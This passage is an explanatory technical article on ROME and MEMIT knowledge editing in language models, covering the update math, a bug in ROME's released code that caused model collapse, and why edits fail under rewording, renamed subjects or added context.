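# Why locate-then-edit updates fail outside the prompts used to compute them

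## How a locate-then-edit update is computed and tested

Locate-then-edit methods change individual facts in a large language model without retraining it. A researcher first finds the part of the network that recall of a fact depends on, then calculates a change to the weights there so that the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The best-known examples are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. Researchers are interested in these methods partly because models go out of date and retraining is expensive. The methods are also useful for studying how networks store knowledge, since a researcher who thinks a fact is stored in a particular matrix can test the idea by rewriting that matrix.

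An edited model usually gives the new answer to the sentence used to compute the edit, but it may not do so for other sentences that call for the same fact. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that changes Slovenia's continent from Europe to Antarctica. The edit often fails when the prompt calls the country "Republic of Slovenia" or places it in a long context. To understand why, one has to know what the update adds to the network's computation and where.

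### Residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. GPT-2 XL, the model in much of the early editing research, has 1.5 billion parameters and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. In each layer an attention component and an MLP component (short for multilayer perceptron) compute one vector apiece and add it to the token's existing vector:

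hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here h is the token's vector, a the attention output, m the MLP output, and l the layer number. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Attention, which consists of several heads, is the only component that moves information between positions. In models of this kind, each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens only, and copies a transformed, weighted mixture of their vectors into the current position. In "The Space Needle is located in", the vector at "Needle" depends on "The Space" but not on the words after "Needle", and this affects how edits respond to rewording.

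The MLP processes each position separately, in two steps. Its first matrix expands the vector, to 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and a nonlinear function follows. The second matrix, W, brings the result back to the original length. ROME and MEMIT edit this second matrix. In the editing literature the vector that enters W is the key, k, and the vector that leaves it, Wk, is the value. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are unrelated.)

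The terms "key" and "value" come from an old idea about using matrices as memories. A matrix W stores a set of key-value pairs if WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the corresponding values. Multiplying W by a stored key then returns roughly the stored value. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the MLP layers of transformers work as key-value memories. The editing methods use a linear version of this idea, in which the key encodes a subject and the value encodes what the model has stored about it. Yan and colleagues show formally that such a matrix responds to an unknown key with a weighted sum of the values it already holds, whereas a database would return nothing.

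### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues worked out how a model turns this kind of stored information into an answer. They used about 1,200 factual queries for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and kept only queries the model answered correctly. Their account has three steps.

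In the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject accumulates information about the subject. The researchers observed this with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one and ranks the tokens the model would then predict. For "Iron Man", the top-ranked tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Across subjects, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Early MLP layers add most of this information. When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero, the share of related tokens fell by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

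Next, information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt, followed by information about the subject. Geva and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, which blocks the last position from attending to chosen tokens over a window of layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, cut the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject's tokens cut it by up to 60%, and the effect peaked in later layers.

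Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads do more than copy a finished answer, since the right word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector.

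The account describes roughly 70% of predictions, which leaves some room for other routes. The logit lens is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the researchers found an attention head whose own parameters link the subject to the answer, so some factual knowledge lies outside the MLP layers. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers play the key role in GPT-type models, while in models based on Qwen the associations are concentrated more in attention.

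### ROME on a single fact

In the Space Needle example, the subject is "Space Needle", the relation is "is located in the city of", and the aim is to replace the object "Seattle" with "Paris".

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, they record all internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and the model then tends to answer wrongly. In the last run, they add the same noise but restore a single clean vector, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on information in the restored vector.

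Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered as much as 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped once the researchers froze the later MLP outputs in their corrupted state, while freezing attention had no comparable effect. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and produce its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

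These results are averages, and individual prompts can differ. In "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" hardly mattered. ROME still always edits at the subject's last token, in a single layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). Edits tested at various tokens and layers generalized best at this token and around this layer. But Peter Hase and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that edits away from the traced site can also change facts.

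The edit itself needs a key, a value and a change to W that connects them.

The edit key, k*, represents "Space Needle". Since the vector at "Needle" varies with the preceding text, Meng and colleagues place sampled prefixes x₁, …, x_N before the subject s and average the resulting keys:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

The model generates the prefixes itself. The main text of the paper mentions 50 of them, between 2 and 10 tokens long. The appendix on implementation gives 20, ten of length 5 and ten of length 10, and the later MEMIT paper also gives these numbers for ROME. The prefixes do help. Without them, ROME's combined score on the tests described below dropped from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding ten prefixes of 50 tokens gave 89.3, and tripling the number of short ones gave 89.2, so on those tests there was little to gain from more variety. (The code released with ROME did not use the averaged key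 throughout, an error that Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, corrected.)

The target value, v*, is the vector that the MLP should put out at "Needle" so that the model says "Paris". No formula gives it directly. Meng and colleagues substitute a trial vector z for the MLP's output at that token and adjust z by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps, to minimize

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P[o* | xⱼ + p] + KL(P_z[· | p′] ‖ P[· | p′])

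In the first term, p is the edit prompt and o* is the new object. This term is small when the model, with z in place, gives "Paris" a high probability after the edit prompt and each of its prefixes. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions with z depart from its predictions without z on the prompt p′, "Space Needle is a". It penalizes vectors that make the model stop describing the Space Needle as a tower. No weights change at this stage. The optimization uses only the edit prompt, its prefixes and the "is a" prompt, and it doesn't test any other consequence of the tower being in Paris.

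The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

This is a least-squares problem with an equality constraint, and it has an exact solution. Assume that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. With a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the constraint, the new matrix must satisfy ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ. Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ:

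(Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into the constraint gives the multiplier:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*·C⁻¹k*)

The change to W is the product of one column vector and one row vector. This makes it a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. Nobody has the keys K that a model stored in training, but the solution needs only the key covariance C (uncentred, so computed without subtracting the mean). Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys collected at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles, not only at subject names. An entire edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

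### What MEMIT changes

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits degrade the model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) designed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once.

One is the constraint. MEMIT does not insist that each new key return exactly its new value. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs, so that a large batch of edits can reach a compromise. If K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the planned changes (for each fact, the new value minus what W returns at present), the update is

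Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the key covariance multiplied by a constant λ, about 15,000 for GPT-J. A larger λ protects old facts better and makes the new ones take hold less firmly.

MEMIT also differs in that it spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. Gradient descent first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at the subject's last token after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies all that is left. The algorithm recomputes the keys after each layer, because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

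After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9% of edit prompts and 88.6% of rewordings. After ROME made 10,000 edits in succession, both figures were about 50%. The two methods perform much more similarly when they edit a single fact. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) treats them as two versions of one objective, which combines preserving old outputs with memorizing new ones, and compares them on 1,000 facts edited one at a time in a single layer. On rewordings, ROME scored 97.9% and MEMIT 97.85% in GPT-2 XL, and 97.25% and 97.05% in GPT-J. The gap was larger in Llama-2-7B, where ROME scored 96.7% and MEMIT 91.7%. Much of any explanation for why ROME edits fail on new prompts should therefore also apply to MEMIT.

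### The retrieval weight

What does the edited matrix do with a key other than k*? Suppose a new prompt mentions the Space Needle and produces the key k at the edited layer. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives

Ŵk = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k*)·k

and inserting the expression for Λ gives

Ŵk = Wk + [(k·C⁻¹k*) / (k*·C⁻¹k*)] (v* − Wk*)

The first term is the output of the old matrix. The difference v* − Wk* is the planned change, which is the same vector for every prompt. The fraction in square brackets is a single number, the retrieval weight, which alone determines how much of the planned change a prompt receives. At k = k* the weight is 1 and the layer returns v* exactly. If the weight is 0, the layer returns its old output. A weight between 0 and 1 adds part of the change, and the weight can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. Because the weight is linear in k, its average over the sampled prefixes is exactly 1, although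 individual prefixes may have higher or lower weights.

Yan and colleagues call the numerator, k·C⁻¹k*, the whitened similarity of the two keys. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives little influence to directions in which keys vary a lot over ordinary text and much more to directions in which they hardly vary. Two keys can therefore look alike and still have a low retrieval weight. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated components with average squares of 100 and 1, and k* is (10, 2). The key k = (10, 0) points in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. But k*·C⁻¹k* is 100/100 + 4/1 = 5, while k·C⁻¹k* is 100/100 + 0 = 1, so a prompt with this key gets a fifth of the planned change. Multiplying C by a constant makes no difference in ROME, since the constant cancels.

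For one fact and one layer, MEMIT's update leads to nearly the same fraction, with C₀ in place of C and an extra 1 in the denominator:

(k·C₀⁻¹k*) / (1 + k*·C₀⁻¹k*)

Even the edit key then receives slightly less than the full change. When MEMIT edits six layers, a new prompt also has to produce a suitable key in each layer.

Four things must hold, then, before an edit can work on a new prompt.

For the edit to take effect, the prompt has to produce a key whose retrieval weight is close to 1. The key at the subject's last token depends only on the text up to that token, so the words after the subject don't affect it. "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle can be found in" therefore have the same key and retrieval weight. Changing the text before the subject or using another name for the subject changes the key.

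The value has to produce the edited answer in the new prompt. With a retrieval weight of 1, the layer outputs v* + W(k − k*), which is v* plus the old matrix W times the difference between the keys. Later layers combine this vector with the rest of the prompt, but gradient descent selected v* for its effect on one wording of the relation.

For the edit to work, the model also has to retrieve the fact at the token used to compute the update. The edited matrix processes every position in the text, but the update acts on keys like the one at "Needle". If the model gathers its information about a subject at another token, as it did with "Windows", the planned change is mostly absent there.

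Lastly, the edit works only if recall passes through the edited layer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, observed in GPT-2 models that ROME's new information enters mainly at the edited layer and that attention heads in later layers, which they call mover heads, carry it to the last token. If the model bypasses the edited layer or gets its answer from parameters above it, it can still produce "Seattle".

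### CounterFact, ZsRE and their rewordings

Researchers mostly evaluate edits on two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released with ROME, has 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false fact to which the model initially assigns a low probability, so a successful edit cannot be explained by what the model had already partly learned. For example, one record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow.

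CounterFact's main measures compare two probabilities. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the edit prompt. Paraphrase success is the same share on two rewordings per record. For specificity, each record has ten prompts about other subjects that share the old object, here other institutions based in Ankara, and the old object should remain the more probable. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three. Meng and colleagues also report magnitudes, the average lead of the new object over the old in percentage points. For ROME, with single edits, they obtained these results:

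| | GPT-2 XL, unedited | GPT-2 XL, ROME | GPT-J, unedited | GPT-J, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (%) | 22.2 | 100.0 | 16.3 | 99.9 |
| Efficacy magnitude | −4.8 | 97.9 | −7.2 | 99.4 |
| Paraphrase success (%) | 24.7 | 96.4 | 18.6 | 99.1 |
| Paraphrase magnitude | −5.0 | 62.7 | −7.4 | 74.1 |
| Specificity (%) | 78.1 | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.9 |

In GPT-2 XL, the new object's average lead shrinks from 97.9 points to 62.7 when the prompt is reworded, even though success rates barely fall. An edit counts as a success whenever the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", even if both are improbable and the model would write something else.

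ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset, and its edits insert true facts. In the version used for editing, each record has a question, one rewording and one unrelated question. The scoring is stricter than in CounterFact, since the right answer must be the model's top prediction. ROME reached 99.8% efficacy in GPT-2 XL. Accuracy on the unrelated questions was 24.2% before and after the edits, but Meng and colleagues consider this a weak test of damage because the questions cover a huge range of topics, while an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

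The rewordings in both datasets are close to the original wording. For Gazi University, the edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and the two test prompts are "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" and "Gazi University is headquartered in". Some test prompts begin with an unrelated sentence. For an edit that changes Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender, one test prompt is "It is found in the Indomalayan realm. Percy Snow plays in the position of". ZsRE has a question about the year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned, and the reworded version is about the date of its launch.

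CounterFact also includes a looser test, in which the model continues openings that call on the fact indirectly, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". The test compares the vocabulary of the continuation with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. ROME raised this similarity in GPT-2 XL from 31.9 to 41.9. However, vocabulary overlap is a crude measure, and the combined score does not include it.

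CounterFact's paraphrases insert the subject's name, unchanged, into a fixed list of templates for each relation. No paraphrase uses another name for the subject, places the request within a page of other text, or uses the fact as one step in a longer inference. Only the few words before the name can make the key at the subject's last token differ from the key in the edit prompt, and the sampled prefixes used to compute k* already account for changes of about that size.

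## ROME's mixed use of keys with and without prefixes

Meng and colleagues average ROME's key over sampled prefixes because a key taken from the bare name would suit prompts that open with "Space Needle" but might miss the same name in the middle of a page. Averaging partly cancels out what each context adds to the key. Edits made in a single fixed context show why this precaution is reasonable. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies edits that train a model on whole passages. The model recalled the new facts poorly when a question came without the passage's earlier text, but its recall almost fully recovered when the researchers restored that text.

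How well averaging works depends on where the prefixes come from. The retrieval weight is linear in the key, so its average over any set of new contexts depends only on the average key in those contexts. With μ for this average key,

average retrieval weight = (μ·C⁻¹k*) / (k*·C⁻¹k*)

If the new contexts resemble the sampled prefixes, μ is close to k* and the average weight is close to 1. Otherwise the average weight can be well above or below 1. Sampling more prefixes of the same kind doesn't solve this, because it only brings k* closer to the average key for that kind of text.

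ROME's prefixes are a narrow sample. Gupta and colleagues give examples such as "Therefore, I like" and "On this day". Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* that MEMIT begins each prefix with one of a few common words, such as "The", "Because" or "You". These openings are short and unrelated to the subject. Chat models may narrow the sample further. *Moir* (2026) reports that text generated from a model's start token kept producing stock phrases like "Certainly!", and that adding a single random token at the beginning made the text more varied. *Moir* uses such text to estimate the key covariance, but ROME's prefixes are also generated by the model itself, so they could have the same weakness.

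### The error in the code

In the update that Meng and colleagues derived, the averaged key k* appears throughout:

Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*·C⁻¹k*)

In 2024, two groups independently found that the released code computes something else. Besides Gupta and colleagues, these were Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, a paper later published as *The Fall of ROME*. If kᵘ is the key from the edit prompt without a prefix, the code's version is

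Δ = (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (kᵘ·C⁻¹k*)

A prompt with key k then receives the planned change v* − Wkᵘ multiplied by

(k·C⁻¹k*) / (kᵘ·C⁻¹k*)

At k = kᵘ this fraction is 1, and the layer returns v* at the subject, so a test on the bare edit prompt gives little sign of a problem. For most subjects kᵘ and k* are also similar, so the two formulas give similar updates.

The update becomes far too large when kᵘ·C⁻¹k* is close to zero. Suppose k*·C⁻¹k* is 10 and kᵘ·C⁻¹k* is 0.04. A prompt that mentions the subject after other text, with a key near k*, then receives about 250 times the planned change. Unrelated words are also affected. A key whose whitened similarity to k* is only 0.1 would receive 1% of the planned change under the correct formula, but here it receives 2.5 times the planned change. Since the edited matrix processes every token, these errors affect all the text the model reads or writes.

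These numbers are close to what Yang and colleagues measured. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 in absolute value in ordinary edits and 0.04 in edits that broke the model. In GPT-J, the figures were 12.78 and 0.04. The numerators differed far less. In GPT-2 XL, their average norm was 79.91 in ordinary edits and 168.55 in edits that broke the model.

Yang and colleagues took the destructive edits from *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. That paper counts a model as collapsed if its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing among at each step) exceeds 1,000. Unedited GPT-2 XL has a perplexity of 68.77 on the researchers' test texts, and a single ROME edit raised this to as much as 26,085. When Yang and colleagues used k* everywhere in the formula, the highest perplexity after the same edits was 70.71, which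 is strong evidence that the mismatch between the keys caused the collapse.

### Averaged keys compared with unprefixed keys

Gupta and colleagues corrected the code in two ways. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as the derivation requires, and p-ROME uses the unprefixed key throughout. They tested both on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, restoring the original model after each edit:

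| | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (%) | 99.92 | 99.74 | 99.90 |
| Paraphrase success (%) | 96.29 | 99.09 | 97.04 |
| Paraphrase magnitude | 71.58 | 70.86 | 63.01 |
| Specificity (%) | 75.80 | 80.62 | 80.00 |
| Combined score | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |

Averaging keys over prefixes improves the success rate on rewordings, but by only about two percentage points. Edits fail on 2.96% of rewordings with p-ROME, which uses unprefixed keys, and on 0.91% with r-ROME, which uses averaged keys. Averaging also increases the new object's average lead on rewordings by almost eight points. It slightly reduces efficacy, as expected, because p-ROME gives the bare prompt a retrieval weight of exactly 1 and r-ROME does not. CounterFact's rewordings often begin with an unrelated sentence, much like the sampled prefixes, so they don't show how well averaging works when the preceding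 text concerns the edited fact.

The original code had the lowest paraphrase success of the three, even though it used the averaged key in the row vector that determines which inputs an edit affects. Using the same key throughout evidently matters as much as choosing the better one.

The differences were larger when Gupta and colleagues applied the 5,000 edits to one model in sequence. Paraphrase success was 96.23% with r-ROME and 94.05% with p-ROME, but only 59.12% with the original code, because one destructive edit is enough to ruin the model for all the others. Specificity was 59.52% with r-ROME and 52.57% with p-ROME, so even the corrected versions did considerable damage to neighbouring facts.

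Gupta and colleagues found destructive edits in CounterFact but none in ZsRE. They listed several differences between the datasets but couldn't determine which one was responsible. The findings of Yang and colleagues suggest the reason is that ZsRE consists of questions, which seldom begin with their subject.

### Why the first token is different

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost every destructive edit had a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) checked this pattern in *KnowledgeDebugger* with three new edits to GPT-2 XL. Changing China's continent to Antarctica with the prompt "China is located on the continent of" multiplied perplexity by 50. An edit about Sri Lanka also had its subject at the start of the prompt, but it did not cause this damage because the subject's last token comes second. An edit to "The capital of Germany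 is" was also harmless in this way, since its subject is a single token but comes later in the prompt. With r-ROME, the China edit's update returned to a normal size.

The reason lies in the attention heads, whose output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ uⱼ, with j ≤ i and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

where uⱼ is the vector the head would copy from position j. The first token has nothing before it. Its weight on itself, α₁₁, must be 1, and the output is simply u₁. "China" at the start of a prompt thus receives only its own information from every head in every layer, while "China" after other words receives a mixture. By the middle layers the two vectors have little in common.

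The keys of first tokens also differ much less from one word to the next than the keys of later tokens do. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues found that first-token keys lay on average 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. When the researchers put random text before the subjects of the destructive edits, the keys moved back into the normal range.

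Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on other models. The encoder of T5-3B lets every token attend to both earlier and later ones, and its first tokens looked no different from the rest. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B place a special start token before all input, which means that the subject is never first. These models survived the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but collapsed when the researchers removed the start token. (Llama-2-7B has a few destructive edits of its own, 21 of CounterFact's 21,919, all with subjects that end in a full stop. Nobody has explained them.)

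Another possible explanation is the position information a model attaches to each token. When Yang and colleagues gave the first token the position embedding of the second, average perplexity after the destructive edits fell from 19,878 to 1,398 in GPT-2 XL but hardly changed in GPT-J. Position thus plays some part in GPT-2 XL, but the edited models were still badly damaged.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They studied two other peculiarities of first tokens: later tokens give them a large share of attention, and their vectors contain a few extremely large numbers. In five models, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of heads that concentrated on this token rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Changing the position information in the first token's attention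 key made little difference in most of the models.

Kiya and colleagues also fed the models one token repeated many times. A mixture of identical vectors is the same as a single one, so every position should behave like the first, and in Llama-3.2-3B every position did develop the extreme values. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) had already linked repeated tokens to the first token in Llama 2. This would explain why, in Yang and colleagues' results, the only destructive GPT-J edits with subjects longer than one token involved names like "Jackson Jackson".

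### The need for a prefix at test time

Using averaged keys throughout prevents the collapse, but for these subjects the edit then fails on its own prompt. The quantity kᵘ·C⁻¹k*, which made the denominator too small in the faulty formula, is now the numerator of the bare prompt's retrieval weight. With the illustrative values above, the weight is 0.04/10, and the prompt receives 0.4% of the planned change. Yang and colleagues therefore added a random prefix from the editing stage to the test prompt as well. The table gives their results for the edits that had caused collapse:

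| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, no prefix at test (%) | 5.19 | 30.59 | 18.65 |
| Efficacy, prefix at test (%) | 100 | 100 | 91.27 |
| Paraphrase success, no prefix (%) | 14.29 | 30.77 | 12.70 |
| Paraphrase success, prefix (%) | 16.88 | 32.94 | 29.37 |

The prefix restores efficacy, which confirms that the key was at fault. However, it changes only the prompt, so someone who begins a question to GPT-2 XL with "China" will still tend to get the old answer. A suitable key is also evidently not enough for a reworded request, since paraphrase success barely improved in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and for CounterFact's other edits it was only 41.88% and 50.00%. (Yang and colleagues take their metrics from a different source than Gupta and colleagues, so their paraphrase figures aren't comparable.)

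### Contexts related to the edited fact

If generic prefixes are part of the problem, then related text before the prompt should weaken an edit, and including such text during editing should help. Park and colleagues tested both predictions. They built a benchmark called CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) from 21,782 CounterFact facts. For each fact, they collected entities that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the old object or the new object, and kept up to five per group, favouring rare ones with a similar meaning. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words about each entity. For an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, one sentence describes Magic Johnson's influence on point guards. Other sentences name the subject or one of the objects.

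Their editing method, CoRE (Context Robust Editing), changes MEMIT in two respects. It uses 15 prefixes built around the subject, the old object and the new object. It also adds a penalty to the loss that determines the target value:

L_prefix = (λ / LD) Σₗ Σ_{i<j} ‖hᵢˡ − hⱼˡ‖²

Here hᵢˡ is the hidden state at layer l after prefix i, L is the number of layers included, D is the length of the vectors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the hidden states are similar after every prefix. Park and colleagues introduced it because MEMIT edits had increased the differences between these states, especially in later layers.

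They made 1,000 edits with each method and scored them strictly. The new object had to appear within 50 generated tokens, and the old one could not appear at all. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Text before the edit prompt | Llama 3, MEMIT | Llama 3, new prefixes | Llama 3, prefixes and penalty | Mistral, MEMIT | Mistral, new prefixes | Mistral, prefixes and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
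| None | 90.9 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| Names the subject | 86.4 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 83.5 |
| Names the old object | 46.4 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| Names the new object | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Related to the subject | 82.2 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Related to the old object | 72.7 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 79.8 |
| Related to the new object | 88.0 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 |

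Averaged over the six kinds of context, the new prefixes add 3.6 percentage points in both models. The penalty adds another 2.3 in Llama 3 and 3.2 in Mistral. Without any context, the whole method gains less than two points, so most of the benefit appears when there is context, as predicted. Specificity hardly changes. But more than a third of the edits still fail when the context names the old object. Some of these failures may come from the scoring, which counts a model as having reverted even if it merely repeats a word from the context.

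CoRE is only partial evidence about keys, though. The new prefixes affect both the averaged key and the target value, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The penalty affects only the target value, so its contribution can't come from a better key.

The content of the context also matters, which a shifted key doesn't easily explain. Any text before the subject changes the key, but Park and colleagues found unrelated text much less harmful than text related to the old object. In a version of the test with a 10-token limit, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after related sentences and 92.4% after random ones. When the same text appeared as a user's message in a chat, the figures were 73.9% and 87.4%. When the model names Tim Cook's employer, it can attend directly to a word like "iPhone" in the context, whatever the edited layer outputs at "Cook".

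Adding more prefixes has also helped little in recent work. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, going from 6 to 18 prefixes did not significantly increase the variety of the resulting value vectors, but changing the words in the prefixes did. *PRISM Edit* (2026) varied the number of context templates from 1 to 10 in a method for facts that change over time. Success on reworded questions about the current answer was 59% with two templates and 45% with ten. The test covered only 100 edits, and extra templates may help less here because the method already optimizes each value over several time periods.

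Changing the update itself can matter more than changing the number or kind of prefixes. In a later run of CHED, *SUIT* (2025) reports average success of 74.5% for MEMIT and 91.0% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions that leave stored facts unchanged, but it does not introduce a new way of sampling prefixes.

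## The Slovenia edit under renamed subjects and long contexts

Averaging the key over prefixes prepares an edit for different preceding text, but not for a different name. In Yan and colleagues' Slovenia edit, the answer often reverts from "Antarctica" to "Europe" when the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia". This is a mild case of renaming because both names end in "Slovenia", so "Republic of" only adds text before the subject's last token. Many other alternative names, such as "USA" for "United States", end in a different token.

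In the 2025 published version of Yan and colleagues' paper, ROME's edits succeed on 100% of edit prompts but about 61% of prompts that use another name for the subject. The success rate is 13% when the name's tokens are shuffled and 90% when a long unrelated text precedes the prompt. An edit counts as successful only if the new object is the model's most probable continuation, which is a stricter test than CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities.

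Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) found a similar gap for renamed subjects in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. They made 120 edits about well-known people, places and other entities. In Llama-2-7B, ROME's accuracy was 99% on the edit itself and 73% when the prompt used another name for the subject, while MEMIT's was 98% and 79%. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's accuracy was 96% and 53%.

### A lower and an upper bound on similarity

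Yan and colleagues attribute the failures to the keys. An edit should affect every key that represents Slovenia and no others. They work out how similar each kind of key may be to the edit key k*.

The derivation starts at the end of the network. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final vector o by that word's output vector w. Write u for the output vector of "Antarctica" minus that of "Europe", so that u·o is the lead of "Antarctica" over "Europe". Before the edit, "Europe" leads by at least ε₁. Afterwards "Antarctica" should lead by at least ε₂. If the edit changes the final vector by Δo, then

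u·o < −ε₁ and u·(o + Δo) > ε₂, and therefore u·Δo > ε₁ + ε₂

If all the probability is on these two words, a lead of ε gives the leading word a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). A probability of 90% therefore requires a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2 (the paper gives 2.30), and a larger lead if other words also have some probability.

The next step connects the final vector to the edited layer. The proof assumes that one attention layer carries the change from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. If the edited layer's output changes by Δv, the final vector changes by

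Δo = a W_V Δv

where W_V is the matrix that attention applies to the vectors it copies and a is the attention weight, which is at most 1. For a prompt with key k, Yan and colleagues take the edit's contribution to be v* multiplied by the whitened similarity β = k·C⁻¹k*. Every key that means Slovenia must then satisfy

β (u·W_V v*) > ε₁ + ε₂

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives the lower bound:

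β ≥ β_min = (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖W_Vᵀu‖ ‖v*‖)

For an unrelated key, the correct answer leads "Antarctica" by some amount ε₃, and the edit must not use up this lead. The paper's upper bound is

|β| ≤ β_max = ε₃ / (max_w ‖w − w*‖ · ‖W_V‖ · ‖v*‖)

where w* is the output vector of "Antarctica" and the maximum runs over all words in the vocabulary.

A longer target value would help the edit reach distant names, since it lowers β_min. But it lowers β_max by the same factor. Dividing one bound by the other removes v* entirely:

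β_min / β_max = [(ε₁ + ε₂) / ε₃] · [max_w ‖w − w*‖ · ‖W_V‖ / ‖W_Vᵀu‖]

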